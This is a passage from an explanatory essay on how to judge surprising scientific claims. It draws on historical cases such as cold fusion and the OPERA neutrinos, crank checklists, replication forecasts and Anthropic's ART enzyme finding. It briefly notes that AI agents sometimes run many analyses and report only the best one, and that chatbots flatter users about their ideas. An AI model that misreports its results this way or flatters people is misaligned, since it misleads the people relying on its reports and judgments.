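Other laboratories soon found the bacteria too, but the bacteria might have been living in tissue that was already damaged rather than causing the damage. Marshall therefore swallowed a culture of them, as did another researcher, Morris. *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013) reports that this produced gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and that the bacteria could be recovered afterwards. Popular accounts sometimes overstate the result. The title *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) refers to an ulcer, but gastritis is a different and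 usually milder condition.

Treatment trials provided stronger evidence. When antibiotics cleared the infection, ulcers usually healed and seldom came back, which is hard to explain if the bacteria were present but did not help cause the ulcers. In 1994, eleven years after the first report, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. In 1997, the CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* attributed at least 90% of ulcers to the infection. That share has since fallen in countries where the infection has become rarer, and painkillers such as aspirin now cause a larger share of cases.

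### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain.

Physicists had two strong reasons to doubt the claim. Atomic nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Ordinary fusion producing that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room.

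The equipment was fairly cheap, so laboratories around the world started trying the experiment within days, although Fleischmann and Pons had released few details. Some announced success. Researchers at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days when they found that heat was affecting their detector. On May 1 a team from Caltech presented extensive negative results and suggested how errors in measuring heat could have misled Fleischmann and Pons. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. A few groups have kept working on cold fusion since then, but none has produced a demonstration that others can reliably repeat.

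The early cold fusion successes were a biased sample of the attempts, because a laboratory that sees extra heat can announce it right away, while one that sees nothing usually checks its equipment and tries again. Counting announcements in the first few weeks would have made cold fusion look much better supported than it was.

### Faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 the European physics laboratory CERN announced that neutrinos it had sent to OPERA, an experiment 730 km away in Italy, seemed to travel about 20 parts per million faster than light. The OPERA team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, measured the distance to within 20 cm, and determined the travel time to within 10 nanoseconds. After months of looking for a fault, the team asked other physicists to help find one.

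Few physicists believed that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Strassler (2012), in *OPERA*, could not recall a conversation with a serious scientist who thought the result was likely to be correct. Symmetry's *Six questions physicists ask when evaluating scientific claims* explains that the effect had passed the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but that this ruled out only a chance fluctuation. Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result* reports that another group at the Italian laboratory found indirect evidence against the result when it looked for radiation that such fast neutrinos should have given off and detected none.

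In November OPERA repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, which made it much clearer when each neutrino had set out. About 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. The shorter pulses removed one possible source of error, but the experiment still relied on the same timing system.

The following February the team reported two possible faults in that system. A badly connected optical fiber could have made the trip seem too short, and an oscillator could have made it seem too long. In March a neighboring experiment, ICARUS, which had its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos had traveled no faster than light. By June, four experiments, including OPERA, agreed that neutrinos did not travel faster than light, and CERN attributed the original result to the fiber.

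The seven ICARUS neutrinos were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct a fault that shifts every measurement in the same direction.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. Most geologists thought the continents had always been roughly where they are now. Wegener pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that matching rocks and fossils lie on both sides of the Atlantic. He also cited traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now tropical. His opponents explained the fossils with land bridges that had later sunk into the sea.

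Wegener was much less convincing about what moved the continents. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed them through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by meters a year, when the true figure is a few centimeters.

Many geologists rejected continental drift outright because it lacked a workable mechanism. But Jeffreys's calculation did not explain the matching rocks and fossils, so it should have made drift less probable without ruling it out.

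The evidence that changed most geologists' minds came from the ocean floor. In the 1960s researchers found strips of rock on either side of undersea ridges, magnetized in alternating directions and arranged almost symmetrically. New floor was evidently forming at the ridges and spreading outward. By the end of the decade, more than thirty years after Wegener's death, most geologists accepted that the continents move, but as parts of larger plates that also carry the ocean floor.

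### What separated right from wrong

The table compares the six cases on the traits people most often use to judge a claim. The last column gives the approximate time from publication or announcement to the evidence or decision that largely settled the matter.

| Case | Credentials in the field | Confidence | Openness to checking | Known mechanism | Early results from others | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
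| Ramanujan: mostly right | None | High | Shared results, withheld most methods | Few proofs | Hardy confirmed some formulas in days | Days to decades |
| Quasicrystals: right | Strong | Sure it wasn't twinning, unsure what it was | High | Theory published weeks later | Reproduced in about two months | 3 years |
| Ulcer bacterium: right | Medical training | High | High | Partial | Bacteria confirmed soon, their role much later | 11 years |
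| Cold fusion: wrong | Strong in electrochemistry, weak in nuclear physics | High | Limited at first | None | Mixed, with some successes withdrawn | 8 months |
| OPERA: wrong | Strong | Trusted the measurement, withheld interpretation | Very high | None | Independent timing contradicted it | 9 months |
| Continental drift: right, wrong mechanism | Scientist from another field | High | High | Proposed one that failed | No direct test available | Over 50 years |

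Credentials are a poor guide to which of these claims were right. A judge who relied on them would have believed OPERA and rejected Ramanujan, who would also have failed most checklists for spotting cranks. Shechtman's expertise helped him rule out twinning in an afternoon, but his claim was credible because of the test's result.

A claimant's confidence is no better a guide to whether the claim is right. The OPERA team was the most cautious of the six about what its result meant, and the result was wrong. Ramanujan was as sure of his mistaken formulas for primes as of his correct work.

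Openness was a virtue in all of these cases, but it did not show who was right. OPERA invited the whole field to look for its mistake, while Ramanujan withheld his methods because he expected Hardy to dismiss them. Openness can help others find an error sooner, but the cost of testing also matters. Laboratories discredited cold fusion within months, despite the missing details, because so many of them could afford to try it.

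Asking whether a claim has a known mechanism would have been misleading in Wegener's case. It is more useful to ask whether the claim conflicts with a theory that has a lot of independent support. Cold fusion conflicted with decades of measurements of nuclear reactions, and OPERA's result conflicted with relativity. The belief that all orderly solids repeat was weaker, because it was a generalization from the crystals people had examined. The belief that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach was also weaker. This test would have separated the right claims from the wrong ones in those four cases, but that is easier to see now. Many crystallographers at the time thought they had a good physical reason to expect repetition, since repeating the lowest-energy arrangement seemed the natural way to build a solid.

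Independent reproduction best distinguished right claims from wrong ones, but quick results could still mislead. The first confirmations of cold fusion were mistaken, and OPERA's repeat of its own experiment had the same fault as the original. Nobody could directly test continental drift for decades. This comparison also favors reproduction, since people regard a claim as right largely because others have reproduced it.

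### Remembering the outsiders who were right

Although six famous cases can show that a rule has exceptions, they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders are right. Half of these claims were right, but a random sample would contain far fewer correct ones. Wolfram, who runs a software company, has for years received messages making bold, poorly supported claims about prime numbers, relativity and other subjects. He tries to skim them, partly because he remembers Ramanujan. History books leave out most such claims, though they include a few notorious failures such as N-rays, a supposed form of radiation.

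This selection can make rejected claims look far more reliable than they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 claims that contradict a consensus, and 5 of them are true. Experts wrongly reject 4 of the true claims and correctly reject 985 of the 995 false ones. A rejected claim then has about a 0.4% chance of being true, slightly less than the 0.5% rate among all 1,000 claims. If historians later write about all 4 rejected true claims but only 2 of the rejected false ones, two thirds of the rejected claims in their books will be true.

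The argument from Galileo holds that a claim deserves belief because experts also rejected someone who was later proved right. The argument is weak because experts reject most false claims too, so their rejection can't be evidence that a claim is true. Timson, in *Swallowing the Science*, compares Marshall and Warren to Galileo, which is harmless now that the evidence supports them. Making the same comparison for an unsettled claim assumes that the claim is true, which is still in dispute.

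*Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* argues that the bacterial explanation of ulcers is itself a mistake that became consensus, on the grounds that the evidence shows only an association. Opposing the consensus, as Marshall did in the 1980s, doesn't make the paper more likely to be right. A better test is whether it can explain why ulcers so seldom return after antibiotics clear the infection.

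Memorable failures can also make people too strict. An internal review board at the National Bureau of Standards had to approve Shechtman's 1984 paper before it could be released. Cahn recalled that the board feared a repeat of polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated and had embarrassed the bureau. The board held many meetings and heard lectures on why fivefold symmetry was impossible before it approved the paper.

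### The cost of waiting

The selection effect is a reason to doubt outsider claims, but ignoring a true one can do serious harm. Weintraub describes ulcer patients who bled to death or had their stomachs removed while Marshall believed he knew of a simple treatment. The CDC estimated in 1997 that 25 million living Americans had had an ulcer.

Skepticism explains only part of the eleven years between Marshall and Warren's first report and the official recommendation. In 1983 they had found only an association, so doctors who prescribed antibiotics to every ulcer patient would have been guessing. Testing the treatment properly meant waiting to see whether the ulcers came back. But doubters could have supported larger trials earlier without accepting the theory, especially since the drugs were familiar and fairly cheap.

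Suppose a treatment has a 5% chance of working and, if it works, would spare a million people a year of illness each year it is in use. Each year's delay in testing it adds an average of 50,000 person-years of illness. That may easily justify a trial, even though the treatment will probably fail. The ulcer case is therefore a better reason to test improbable claims early than to believe them on less evidence.

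### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hardy trusted the Ramanujan formulas he couldn't prove because almost no one could have invented them. That reasoning is much weaker with a language model, which can produce many plausible formulas in an expert's style. A judge could still follow the rest of Hardy's method by looking for known results among the formulas and trying to prove a few of the others.

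An AI system's willingness to stand by a claim is also weaker evidence for the claim than a human scientist's. A friend at the bureau warned Cahn that putting his name on the quasicrystal paper could ruin his reputation. He signed it anyway, which was some evidence that he had examined the data carefully, although many people have risked their careers on mistakes. An AI system takes no such risk, but it also has no reason to defend a failed idea to avoid embarrassment, as Pauling may have done.

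An AI scientist can repeat its work from the beginning with no memory of its earlier results, which Ramanujan could not do. The repeat can use different data or hide the names of the variables. This can expose a finding that depended on one lucky run, but repeated runs of the same model on the same data can share a fault, as OPERA's two measurements did because they used the same timing system.

AI research could also avoid the selection effect that distorts the history of outsiders. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central register of all AI-generated hypotheses. With a complete register, a judge could count a system's failures as well as its successes. It would be hard to get operators to enter every hypothesis before testing it, since they could easily test thousands in private and register only the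 promising ones.

Bisht and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on the published literature would probably have discarded Shechtman's pattern because it contradicted what the model had learned. They did not test this, and people made the same mistake. According to NIST, at least one other scientist had seen similar patterns before Shechtman and filed them away. The discovery needed only one researcher who kept looking, but AI models may vary less than people do. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two fields of natural science, the answers tended to converge, so if one model dismisses an anomaly, the others may well dismiss it too.

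## Screening by surface traits

The easiest check uses only the write-up. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, subtly wrong proofs written by language models may soon overwhelm the people who could check them. Someone therefore has to decide which findings are worth studying before anyone studies them. That decision usually rests on surface traits, which are features visible in the write-up alone, such as style, citations, format and the author's standing.

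### Three checklists

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He wanted to avoid a lifetime of proofreading for cranks without missing the next Ramanujan. He listed ten warning signs that readers can look for in the text without considering who wrote it. They range from not using TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use, to relying on techniques that seem too weak for the problem. He cautioned that a paper can show some of the signs and be right, or show none and be wrong.

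*The Crackpot Index*, by the mathematical physicist John Baez, took a more satirical approach in 1998. A new theory of physics starts with −5 points. It gains 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for each undefined new term, 40 if its author invokes Galileo, and 50 if it makes no concrete testable predictions. Most items describe how cranks behave, but a few concern the theory itself, such as logical inconsistency or a conflict with a real experiment.

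In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked outsiders to do only three things: learn the field, confront the obvious objections, and present the discovery completely and clearly. His example is a paper claiming that dark matter is unnecessary, whose model seems to violate standard perturbation theory. A working cosmologist would look in the introduction for a paragraph explaining why the usual theory doesn't apply, and would throw the paper away if there were none.

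All three authors assumed that most such claims are false. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, which adds five signs to Aaronson's ten, gives an unread major proof from somebody unexpected at most a 5% chance of being right.

### Why the checklists worked

Typesetting doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. Checklists of surface traits worked because people learned to produce good formatting, correct vocabulary and relevant citations through training that also taught them to find their own mistakes.

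Aaronson guessed that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, and he could think of only a few people whose correct work fails it, such as the physicist David Deutsch. The test was always much better at exposing bad papers than at identifying good ones. Suppose that 2% of correct breakthroughs also fail. A claim's chance of being true then drops from 5% to about 0.2% if it fails the test, and rises to about 11% if it passes.

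Anyone can now use a language model to write a paper in TeX. Once nearly all false claims pass a surface check like this, passing leaves the probability that a claim is true at 5%. Failing would still count against a paper, but few papers now fail. A hasty study with thin results can now have clean figures, correct references and confident prose, a combination that *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls "polished mediocrity".

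### Does polished prose still track quality?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They built a detector of AI assistance by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing word frequencies in the two versions. They then applied it to about 260,000 newer manuscripts from three preprint archives. They measured the complexity of the writing by word and sentence length, and the quality of a paper by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

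More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

AIChE's press account, *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, overstates what the study measured. In it, study leader Mathijs de Vaan says that among human authors, poor writing went with poorer research. But the study measured complexity, such as long words and sentences, and a very clear paper would score low on that. The study also ran its detector only on abstracts and probably missed authors who edited the model's text heavily. Some of the reversal could therefore come from careless authors who pasted in ornate prose unedited. Publication is also an imperfect measure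 of quality, especially for preprints that had only a few months to get published.

The finding also doesn't mean that AI assistance is itself a bad sign. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzed 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. It is safest to give complex or polished prose no weight for or against a finding. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on prose will turn to authors' pedigrees and institutions, which were a poor guide in the historical cases.

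### Sorting Aaronson's ten signs

The table separates the signs a language model can avoid at almost no cost from those that depend on the argument.

| Sign | Kind | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No TeX | Form | Any model can write it |
| 2. Authors misunderstand the question | Content | Definitions look right, but the proof may answer a different question |
| 3. Method would prove something much stronger, perhaps false | Content | Little |
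| 4. Conflict with an impossibility result the authors never mention | Content | A model can mention the result without resolving the conflict |
| 5. Firm claims turn vague by the end | Form | A model can sound certain throughout |
| 6. No new idea | Content | Weaker, because a machine can try more routine approaches |
| 7. No use of earlier work | Mostly form | References are free, but using them properly isn't |
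| 8. Pages of standard material | Form | One instruction removes them |
| 9. Grand talk about consequences | Form | One instruction removes it |
| 10. Techniques too weak for the problem | Content | Still useful, but hard to apply |

Anyone can give a model Aaronson's list and ask for a paper that shows none of the signs. The model can remove the signs that concern form just by changing the wording, but it would have to repair the argument to remove sign 3.

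Sign 3 is the most useful of the ten because a reader can often apply it without following every step of a proof. Aaronson's example concerns 3SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can be met at once. Most experts believe that no fast method solves every such puzzle. A fast method does exist for 2SAT, the version with two statements per condition. If someone claims to prove that 3SAT has no fast method, a reader can replace "three" with "two" throughout the proof. If the proof still seems to work, it is wrong, because it would also show that 2SAT has no fast method.

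A reviewer named Luca, commenting on Aaronson's post, described an author who failed this test. The author replied that a key step did not apply to 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reply assumes 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which the paper had set out to prove.

The same test works on data. Kusumegi and colleagues also reported that researchers posted 36% to 60% more preprints after they started using language models, depending on the archive. They counted each researcher as starting in the first month when their detector flagged one of that researcher's papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) noticed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that a month with many papers is more likely to include a flagged one, while the months before the first flag can't include any flagged papers. The comparison therefore starts from months with unusually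 few papers.

Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis and found an increase of roughly 43%. They also flagged papers for containing the words "data", "paper" or "find" and got about 45%. Flagging papers at random gave about 35%. The method showed an increase of about 12% even on data from before ChatGPT existed. Language models may still make researchers more productive, but this method would show an increase even if they didn't. The objection doesn't affect the result about prose, which did not depend on when anyone started using a model.

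Sign 4 helps readers who know what a field has ruled out. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on how fast quantum computers can solve one problem, and could later reject papers that claimed to beat that limit without reading them. A language model can easily write the paragraph that Carroll's cosmologist looks for, so its presence is now weak evidence that a paper is sound. The paragraph is still useful, because if the authors say which step avoids the known obstacle, the reader can check that step.

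Signs 6 and 10 depend more on judgment. In 2002 three researchers in India published a fast, correct method, based on fairly elementary mathematics, for testing whether a number is prime. One of Aaronson's commenters said that the paper showed signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in it and a good reason why nobody had tried it sooner.

Sign 6 also assumes that if routine manipulation could solve a famous problem, somebody would already have solved it. This assumption is less convincing when a machine can try far more combinations of known methods than people have had the patience to try.

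AI authorship does not belong on the list of traits to screen for. Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that some mathematicians complained that OpenAI's breakthroughs breached academic norms. That may be a fair complaint about how OpenAI behaved, but it doesn't make the theorems false.

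### Applying the content signs to an invented claim

Suppose an AI scientist analyzes the medical records of 400,000 adults and reports that a common hay fever tablet greatly extends life. People who took it for at least five years were half as likely to die within ten years as people who never took it. Doctors believe the tablet has no such effect. The paper has 80 relevant references, a modest tone and a section on limitations, so it shows none of the form signs.

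A reader applying sign 3 asks whether the method would give the same answer for something that can't extend life. To count as a long-term user, a patient has to survive for five years after the first tablet. Long-term users can therefore die only in the second half of the ten years, while non-users can die at any time. If 1% of people die each year and the tablet does nothing, about 5% of long-term users and 10% of non-users will die. With this method, five years of eye drops or library membership would also seem to halve the death rate.

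The result also conflicts with simple arithmetic, which is a version of sign 4. The AI scientist attributes the benefit to fewer deaths from heart disease, but heart disease caused only a quarter of the deaths in the records. Preventing all of those deaths would cut total deaths by 25%, not the reported 50%.

Sign 6 is less conclusive here. The analysis uses standard statistics on the kind of records researchers have had for decades, and the paper doesn't explain why they missed such a large effect. Perhaps nobody looked for it, since an AI scientist can test thousands of drugs that no person would have bothered to check.

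A reader could find the first two problems in ten minutes by reading the description of the method. Because of them, the study would have produced this result whether or not the tablet extends life, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The reader can give the paper low priority and ask for one new analysis that starts the comparison at year five for both groups and counts only people still alive then. An AI scientist could do that in minutes. If the effect survives, the paper deserves a closer look, including an audit of the code and logs, because reading the manuscript is no substitute for that audit.

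### How well readers predict replication

Several projects have tested how well people can predict from a paper whether its findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four of them, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the replication results came out, researchers filled in surveys and then traded in prediction markets, where a contract paid out only if a finding replicated. The contract's price served as a forecast of the probability that the finding would replicate.

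About half of the findings replicated. The markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, both better than chance. The markets were much more reliable when they predicted failure. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, but only about two-thirds of those they expected to replicate did. In terms of Bayes' rule, a favorable market forecast was only about twice as common for findings that replicated as for findings that failed (a likelihood ratio of about 2), while an unfavorable one was about nine times as common for findings that failed as for findings that replicated.

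Accuracy was similar in later projects. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports median accuracies of 73% for markets and 68% for structured group discussions, checked against 37 replications. Three automated systems in the same program did worse, failing to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*).

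Much of the human forecasters' success may come from p-values alone. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Those rates imply that a rule using only that cutoff would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes markets whose opening prices were set from p-values alone. The opening prices were right 76% of the time, and the final prices, after trading, were right 69% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but trading clearly didn't improve accuracy much.

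In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used the original p-values and a model of how large true effects tend to be in each field to forecast whether findings would replicate. Across 70 studies, the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so neither method was especially accurate. They also estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only a 10% to 25% chance of reaching significance again in a replication of the same size. Small studies often miss real effects, so this low chance doesn't mean that most such findings are false.

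These forecasts may not work as well for AI scientists. A p-value is weaker evidence if the system ran many analyses and reported the best one, as agents sometimes do. Vu and Faridani's model also depends on the typical size of true effects in a field, which may be much smaller across the hypotheses of an AI scientist that tests thousands of unlikely ones. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that forecasters could predict the results of a project with 22 new hypotheses, where they had no original p-values to go on.

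Forecasts also can't replace replication. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026) that markets have some predictive value but that running the replication is much more informative. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that different measures of credibility were only weakly related, which makes a general shortcut for judging credibility unlikely.

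### Sanity checks for a claimed breakthrough

Authors can screen their own claims before sharing them. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who believe they have made a discovery while talking to a chatbot. Typical warning signs are a long conversation in which the chatbot confirms the breakthrough, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, and words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "recursive".

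The post recommends that an author give the work to a different model, with memory and personalization turned off, and ask for a critical assessment without saying whose work it is. Models tend to flatter people about their own ideas. The post also advises the author to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and not to take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away.

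The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis and design an experiment that would show if it is false. The author publicly registers the prediction and the planned analysis before running the experiment. Eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from this step. The author should complete both steps before writing the shortest clear version of the claim and sharing it with the data and analysis.

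The second step is much more informative than the first, because a registered prediction leaves less room for opinion. AI models reviewing a paper can also be swayed by good presentation. One commenter found that they disagreed widely about a draft the commenter considered crank-flavored. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it as excellent and insightful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty.

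Some commenters thought the post would exclude good work. One pointed out that science also includes exploratory studies, new equipment and simpler explanations of known results, none of which need a new hypothesis and experiment. Eggsyntax largely agreed but feared that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse.

Another commenter objected that real breakthroughs may look unpromising at first, which is why experts haven't pursued them. A model might then favor ideas that merely sound clever and dismiss a good one that sounds stupid. This is a serious objection to screening by how odd a conclusion seems, but a weaker one to the content signs, because a strange conclusion can have a sound argument behind it. It still applies to sign 10, since a technique may seem too weak only because nobody has understood what it can do.

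### What the screen can decide

A screen can help an editor decide what to read first, but it can't establish which claims are true. If an editor receives 200 bold claims, of which 10 are true, and screens them as accurately as the prediction markets did in Gordon and colleagues' data, about 9 true claims and 88 false ones will pass. That halves the reading and loses perhaps one true claim, but about 90% of the remaining claims are false. A screen for AI-written claims could easily do worse, since traders in those markets judged papers that people had written and journals had already accepted.

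The reading order should also depend on the stakes and on how much work the next check would take. A rejected author should get a specific reason, such as the step where "three" could be replaced with "two", because a good reply would justify another look.

Screening by surface traits is unnecessary when a decisive check takes little time or effort. Aaronson expected some readers of the ten signs to reply that everyone should write proofs a computer could check, and he compared this to telling emergency room staff that accidents would be less serious if people wore seat belts. But AI scientists now often supply such proofs, and running the checker on one can take less time than judging whether the paper looks serious.

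## Stating the exact claim and checking that it is new

A claim that passes a first reading still has to be stated exactly before anyone can test it. Announcements often combine several claims, some well supported and some barely supported, so a judge who accepts or rejects all of them together will probably be wrong about some.

Suppose an AI scientist announces that a common antibiotic is much less stable than pharmacists believe. The judge should first restate the claim precisely enough that a measurement could refute it, because almost any result could seem to fit "much less stable". A better version is that a 1% solution, kept in the dark at 25°C, loses half its strength in 30 days. A laboratory that still had 90% of the drug after 30 days under those conditions would have refuted that claim. The finding can't be checked until someone commits to a statement this specific.

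Next, the judge separates what the system observed from what it inferred. Here the system observed that an instrument's signal was shrinking and inferred that the drug was breaking down, but the drug might instead have been sticking to the glass.

The third step is to name the accepted statement that the claim contradicts and trace it to its original evidence. If a handbook gives the antibiotic a half-life of two years, the judge looks up the source of that number. It may come from an old paper that tested dry powder, in which case it doesn't conflict with the claim.

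The judge searches for earlier work, published and unpublished, only after restating the claim, because the restated claim gives the drug, the conditions and the number to look for. A search for "unstable antibiotic" returns thousands of papers.

### When an AI disagrees with an accepted value

The third step matters most when an agent reports that a long-accepted number is wrong. Wrong values, like true hypotheses in the earlier example, may be so rare that most such reports are false. If 1% of a handbook's values are wrong, an agent that flags only 2% of the correct ones will raise more false alarms than true ones.

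AI systems do better at finding slips that can be caught by reading a single paper. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi et al., 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers about AI. Experts reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). Such slips are common, whereas many people have usually used an accepted value and could have noticed a problem with it.

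Redoing the arithmetic is enough to settle some disputes. In 2024 a widely reported study estimated that black plastic kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms of a flame retardant a day, close to the safety limit it gave of 42,000. The limit should have been 420,000, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight multiplied by 60 kilograms. The chemist Joe Schwarcz noticed the error, and volunteers then started the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI models to look for similar errors in other papers.

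Others depend on definitions. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse used an AI literature-search agent and human reviewers to audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of them. A later expert review for the benchmark's makers also covered health questions and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. One disputed answer was that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and theorists expect it to be a reactive solid. Whether the answer is wrong depends on whether "noble gas" means any element in a particular column of the periodic table or a gas that hardly reacts.

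In harder cases the original source does give the accepted number, and the judge has to ask how good the method was. For more than thirty years biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes. The figure came largely from Theophilus Painter, who in the early 1920s counted chromosomes in thin slices of testis, where they lay crowded together. He at first hesitated between 46 and 48. Later researchers who expected 48 tended to count 48. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan reported a count of 46 from cells in which they had spread the chromosomes apart. Anyone who traced the old figure in 1950 would have learned that it rested on slides that were hard to read. That would have been a good reason to take a count of 46 seriously, though only better slides could confirm it.

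An accepted value can also be wrong because it was calculated from another accepted value that was wrong. Robert Millikan's 1913 figure for the charge of the electron was about 0.6% too low because the figure he used for the viscosity of air was slightly off. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same viscosity would have repeated the error. Physicists found it after a different method, based on X-rays, gave a higher charge. The judge should therefore trace both a measurement and its inputs.

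Corrections should also be traced to their source. According to a popular story, spinach became known for its iron because a 19th-century chemist misplaced a decimal point. When the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the source in 2010, he found no evidence of the misplaced point. He traced the story to a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* that gave no reference for it. A language model trained on hundreds of copies of the story could easily flag the old iron figure because of this mistaken explanation. An agent that says a value is wrong should therefore have to produce the original page and point to the mistake on it.

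### What Anthropic's agents found

Some surprising findings contradict no accepted statement, and the argument is about whether they are new. A prominent case is Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on September 23, 2026. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for gene editing. It stores short guide sequences between repeats in the DNA, and the guides direct an enzyme to matching targets.

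Anthropic calls the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 this one brief, and about 950 agents worked on it for 21 hours. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They gathered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to about 20 reports for people to read.

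An agent found ART on a detour, when it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems and checked whether anyone had already published a description. In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the discovery interested them because ordinary software sorts sequences by features that people chose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for.

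The announcement contains at least seven claims, and the evidence for them differed greatly as of mid-October 2026.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An array of 3 to 21 repeats lies near the enzyme's gene | Direct reading of the DNA |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Laboratory tests, and published data from one virus in which they made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection |
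| The enzyme is active | Not shown |
| The short RNAs direct the enzyme | A guess from similar systems |
| ART can edit genes | None |
| Nobody had noticed the array and partner gene before | No earlier publication known, but another team says it knew of the repeats |
| Claude found ART by itself | The search ran without people, who then directed the later analysis |

The case that ART could be a gene-editing tool rests on its resemblance to known systems. Manney (2026), in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, quotes Anthropic's argument that only a handful of other systems combine these characteristics, and that all of them can be programmed to cut, copy or paste DNA. This resemblance is a good reason to run more experiments, but it is weak evidence of what ART does, partly because the agents had searched thousands of candidates for something striking and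 were likely to find some resemblances by chance.

Outside scientists mostly judged the finding interesting but preliminary. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang calls the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota notes that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or a mechanism.

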